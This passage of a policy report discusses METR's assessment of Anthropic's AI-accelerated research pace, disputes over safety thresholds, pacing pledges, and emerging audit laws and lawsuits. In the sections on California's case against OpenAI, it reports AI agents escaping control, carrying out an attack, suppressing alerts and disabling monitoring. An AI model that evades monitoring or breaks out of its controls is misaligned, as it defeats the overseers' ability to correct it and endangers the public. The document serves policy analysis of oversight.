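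METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's own figures from around the same time were lower. Its September figure of "at least 1.5" neither established nor excluded a sustained doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR had included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed less about the method than readers might infer from the headline numbers.

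Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can easily mark. A model that gets better at these may not improve as much at choosing which experiment to run. METR also considered errors in the other direction, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated real-world gains.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the rate would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

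AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR's guess also depends partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they tried far more. AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

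Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack produced much higher estimates. In October, employees voted with emoji that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

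Both numbers could be right. Suppose half of a project's time is spent programming, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is spent waiting for a training run, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes about 54 per cent as long, so it goes less than twice as fast, even though the programmer feels 12 times quicker.

Researchers had raised similar doubts in the spring, when Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its employees four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test of such a claim. If AI sped people up fourfold at everything, Anthropic would be as happy to keep its AI tools as to lose them and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post considers this very unlikely.

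In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them a median of three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected such a gap. All these figures were self-reported, and METR saw tentative reasons to think even the lower ones were too high.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it agreed on with METR's embedded team in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

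The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's models improving over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it learned more. Without the missing material, readers can't judge the conclusion, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

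Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would also show rivals how to go faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

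The second reason is a good one for anybody who favours pacing. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had a commercial reason to remove those details. A second evaluator or a government body could have read the full version and reported whether it supported METR's conclusions, without publishing the methods.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers at least know that the public case is weaker than the one METR saw. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic and received an offer. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

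METR's sharpest criticism was of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

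The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically negligible, but it mattered to readers because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a doubling, and the public wording put the company clearly below it. METR could show how uncertain Anthropic was only because it had access to the private version.

### Why this doesn't settle whether the pledges worked

METR's main measurement could have missed even a total halt in development, because its comparison covers roughly a year and less than seven weeks of that came after Amodei's essay. If Anthropic had been progressing at exactly twice the old rate and then stopped completely on 12 September, its average for the year would have fallen only to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is still within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

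There is also no comparison group. The Gujarat trial had hundreds of plants to compare, but this case involves only Anthropic, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the pledges. Moving at twice its old rate would be a large slowdown if AI tools would otherwise have tripled that rate, but no slowdown at all if the company would have doubled it anyway.

METR examined only one developer, too. Its report can't show whether OpenAI and Google slowed down or sped up after September.

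METR originally planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have addressed pacing more directly. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that takes pacing seriously might be expected to move computing power from capabilities to safety. Evaluators could repeat the check every few months at several developers and record when large training runs start. This would be more useful for checking a pledge than another estimate of the pace with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

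The assessment refutes the idea that frontier development was already slowing on its own before the pledges. Evaluators can also use it as a baseline for 2027 if Anthropic lets them see the same data again.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development. Its conditional promises to delay development also concern models that could dramatically speed up research, so reaching the threshold could affect whether it delays development.

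Outsiders and Anthropic gave several different answers in 2026:

| When | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | The speedup has not reached a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| November | Ajeya Cotra of METR | The threshold appears to have been crossed already |
| By early November | Anthropic, amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
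| 9 November | Anthropic, system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment | The company has met it, judging by expected future models |

The July judgement comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, and both thought the danger was still some way off. Their dispute was about whether the warning had been triggered.

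Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's seemingly contradictory statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it had based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

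That is a sensible way to treat an early warning, because a company that waits until a model has demonstrably doubled its research pace will already be doing the faster research. But two honest evaluators could then disagree about the same data, since one might judge the current model and the other the next one. The threshold needs to specify which model to judge.

Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published its review. The review may have contributed, but the timing doesn't show that it did. Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and companies have good reason to be cautious in a prospectus because investors can sue over undisclosed risks.

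### What Anthropic did by December

McCandlish had promised a further report on Anthropic's pace and its position against the threshold, as well as new steps on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced some of these steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic set itself a 14-day waiting period before it may use any new model that goes beyond the current frontier for research on later ones. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

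The waiting period gives people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor. Researchers can keep using older models in the meantime, so the wait slows development less than a complete halt would. Embedded evaluators could check compliance fairly easily from records of which models Anthropic's researchers used. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The training runs for Models 2, 3 and 4 ended roughly one to two months apart, so at that pace a model might be superseded before researchers were allowed to use it.

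The six-week delay is the clearest sign that a developer acted on the call for pacing. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay offsets only part of the acceleration. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at twice the old rate would bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as before. Anthropic would have to stop for half of every year to return to the old average.

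The evidence for the delay also comes from Anthropic. To verify it, outsiders would need to know when the company had originally meant to start and what its researchers did in the meantime. METR's embedded team could find out, but its November assessment ended too early to cover any of this.

There is less sign of restraint elsewhere. Google DeepMind had backed the September call, but Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released from mid-October, the latest on 18 November. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both companies had probably been developing their models for some time, so the launches don't prove that either ignored the call. Still, supporting pacing in September didn't stop a company from releasing a stronger model in November.

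### The case against pacing

Trump objects that holding the industry back is a mistake. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports his promise on the day of the Accord, and Axios had reported earlier that month that he thought a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. A president can act quickly in an emergency, but only if he knows about it, and much of METR's evidence was inside a private company. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also rejected Amodei's call. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

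Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem and otherwise carry on. That works for a fault the company can find and that would hurt its own customers. It doesn't help if the danger comes from the overall speed of research, because each company can truthfully report that its latest model passed its tests.

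Another common objection, which Freedom Bunker makes sarcastically, is that China would not slow down. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a 12-month one. America could accept that loss once or twice, but not as a permanent policy, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

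Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice that rivals will copy, but to do so it competes at the frontier, which encourages them to go faster. Mowshowitz argues that this is a poor trade-off if Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. METR's finding gives this argument some support, since the developer that called most loudly for a slower pace had just doubled its own speed.

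Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries about who would enforce a legal limit on the pace of AI development. He complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant for them and keeping others out. A voluntary slowdown needs no such officials, and newcomers could catch up while the leaders waited. That makes it harder to abuse than a legal limit, but also harder for the leaders to sustain.

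## What laws and courts add to voluntary evaluation

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI both exist because the companies agreed to them. A law can require an evaluation without the company's consent, and it can punish a company for misleading people about its safety. By the end of 2026, the European Union and several American states had begun to require evaluations. American regulators and attorneys general were trying to punish companies for misleading safety claims, mostly under consumer-protection laws that long predate frontier AI.

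### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it therefore breaks a promise and also loses its easiest defence against a charge of breaking the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

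Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. This is firmer than the wording of the developers' own frameworks. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a good deal because so few evaluators are available.

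The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order the developer to withdraw it. But the powers were only four months old at the start of December, and a developer worried about a European order could launch its model elsewhere first.

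### State laws and the auditors they need

Illinois has gone further than other states in requiring outside review. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, each developer must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

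None of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, so this kind of audit would fill a gap. But the developer hires the auditor, just as Gujarat's factories hired theirs, and a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue $600 million. The same company takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

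Two other California bills concern the auditors. The original 2025 text of SB 813 let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the model had caused. That would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The original AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would help the public identify bad auditors, though it wouldn't settle what auditors should check.

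### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which representatives from both parties introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would create a national system of private verifiers. The duties it imposes would vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that an independent organisation would have to judge a company's safety protocols rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

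Fathom (2026), which promotes this model, says the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. This would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient, which the Illinois requirement to hire an auditor does not do by itself. However, Fathom also wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the quoted phrase describes the July bill fairly, a verifier could find a serious weakness long before the government had much power to act on it.

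| Rule | Who is covered | Who evaluates | What they check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent external evaluators | The model's systemic risks | Enforceable through the Act since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The developer, which describes any outside review | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | January 2026 |
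| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer, which describes any outside review | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party the developer hires | Compliance with the law's framework requirements | 2028 for audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations | Licensed private verifiers | Whether safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk | Not yet law |

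The bill's standard of acceptable risk is open to argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, made a similar point at a panel in December, saying that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. He suggested building on established standards bodies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but the paper's findings support his point that lawmakers need to define what audits measure.

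At the start of December, Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The two versions also treat state law differently. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the July text would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The outline she released on 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, she had not released the full text,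 according to Broadband Breakfast (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September. Two of the three speakers on the December panel didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year. The third, Schruers, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

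### Rules about risk, not speed

These laws and bills govern what a developer has to test, disclose, report or have someone else check. None of them limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

The European Code comes closest to slowing development. Its signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That could stop a project, but the developer sets the criteria and makes the initial judgement. The Commission's power to restrict a model affects its sale more directly than its training, and much of the risk from agents working inside a company arises before any sale.

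The Illinois audits are also so far apart that, at the pace of Anthropic's internal models in 2026, a developer could build and replace several generations of models between them. Trahan's proposed audits of recursive self-improvement would at least show the government how much AI was speeding up its own development, and would help enforce a limit on the speed of development if Congress ever passed one. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would be such a limit, at least for models used to build their successors.

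### How a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

Companies don't have to promise that their AI is safe, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against public claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

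Privacy promises became enforceable this way. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises to users, and in 2012 the company accepted an order that required regular outside assessments. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The assessments did little to prevent the alleged violations. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, and PwC judged the company's privacy controls effective for a period when Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained users' data.

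The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News, it is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. The marketing materials would let the agency compare what the companies told the public with what their records show. But a subpoena isn't a finding of guilt, and Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the inquiry.

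Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the inquiry also includes METR. The evaluator may be included only because it has useful records, since its notes and drafts could show what a developer knew and what the developer removed from a public report. If the FTC obtained them, the redacted information would reach a government that can punish the company. But developers might respond by showing evaluators less.

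### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has made more specific accusations. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, which Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling "entirely foreseeable". He makes two claims:

- OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards.
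- It broke California's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading people about its safety.

In the second claim, Bonta's office says that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses it of obstructing the state's inquiries. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

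No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack, but California still has to prove what the company knew beforehand, that its statements were misleading, and that the danger amounted to a public nuisance. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and cites the independent report on the attack as a sign of its openness.

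That report probably can't settle the case for either side. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked, which is close to the centre of the lawsuit. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents on that subject and make its employees answer questions under oath. This power may be the most useful thing a lawsuit adds to a voluntary investigation, though the answers could take years.

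The complaint also draws on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Bonta cites its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. A company that had published nothing would have given him less to use. If developers conclude that disclosure exposes them to lawsuits, they will publish less. Compulsory incident reporting can partly solve this, because developers can't protect themselves by withholding incidents they must report.

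When California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he also signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments from the company, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico. The state could ask for these commitments because OpenAI needed its clearance, and few evaluators ever have that kind of leverage.

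Other states have sued over harm to ordinary ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users the product was safe, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The states have also yet to prove their allegations in these suits. Because consumers use ChatGPT, it is easier to connect a false assurance with the person it misled.

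### Promises that are hard to enforce

The connection is much weaker for promises about evaluators and pace. If OpenAI never gives assessors the employee-like access Altman pledged, a regulator would have to show that the pledge was misleading when he made it and that it mattered to customers. Probably few customers chose ChatGPT because of outsiders' access to OpenAI's internal systems. A case based on "We need to pace the frontier" would be even harder to make, because the statement specifies neither a speed nor a date.

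California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their own frameworks, so the state doesn't need to find a misled customer. But a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the ban does little to stop a company from publicly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

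Laws against deception can make developers more careful about keeping specific promises, but they also give developers' lawyers a reason to make those promises vaguer. A statutory duty avoids this problem because the developer can't rewrite it.

### Whether voluntary schemes lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary evaluation can argue that legislators need existing practices to copy. Safety frameworks began as company policies in 2023, and California, New York and Illinois now require them. An audit law also needs auditors who have some idea of what to ask for, which is hard to learn without spending time inside a developer. METR's work at Anthropic and the pilots at OpenAI are training such people before Illinois's first audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that Congress could move quickly on disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing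 because large developers and safety advocates already supported them.

The opposing view is that developers support these measures because they are based on the developers' own voluntary policies. A law that requires a company to publish and follow its own framework may also leave gaps in that framework unfilled. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reports. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that developers probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps in.

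Critics also say that voluntary schemes delay legislation. They can point to the White House Accord, a promise of self-policing that Trump and congressional leaders celebrated when no serious AI bill had reached the House floor. However, the Accord is too recent to explain most of the delay, and there is better evidence for direct political opposition as a cause.

Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC, which is now investigating the developers, proposed treating some state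 AI laws as overridden by federal rules, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The officials behind these three actions already opposed regulation and didn't need a voluntary scheme to justify them.

The order of events is also evidence against the claim that voluntary schemes prevent law. Developers made their White House and Seoul commitments in 2023 and 2024, and Europe and three American states then adopted binding rules. Those rules might have come sooner or been stricter without the commitments, but nobody can observe that. There is much stronger evidence that developers influenced the content of the rules, because the statutes require documents that the companies had already been publishing.

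A fair test of a new law is therefore whether it requires something that most developers were not already doing. The leading companies were mostly publishing frameworks already, so a duty to publish one adds little for them. Illinois's annual audit is a new requirement for most developers, and Trahan's audits of recursive self-improvement would be too if Congress passed her proposal.
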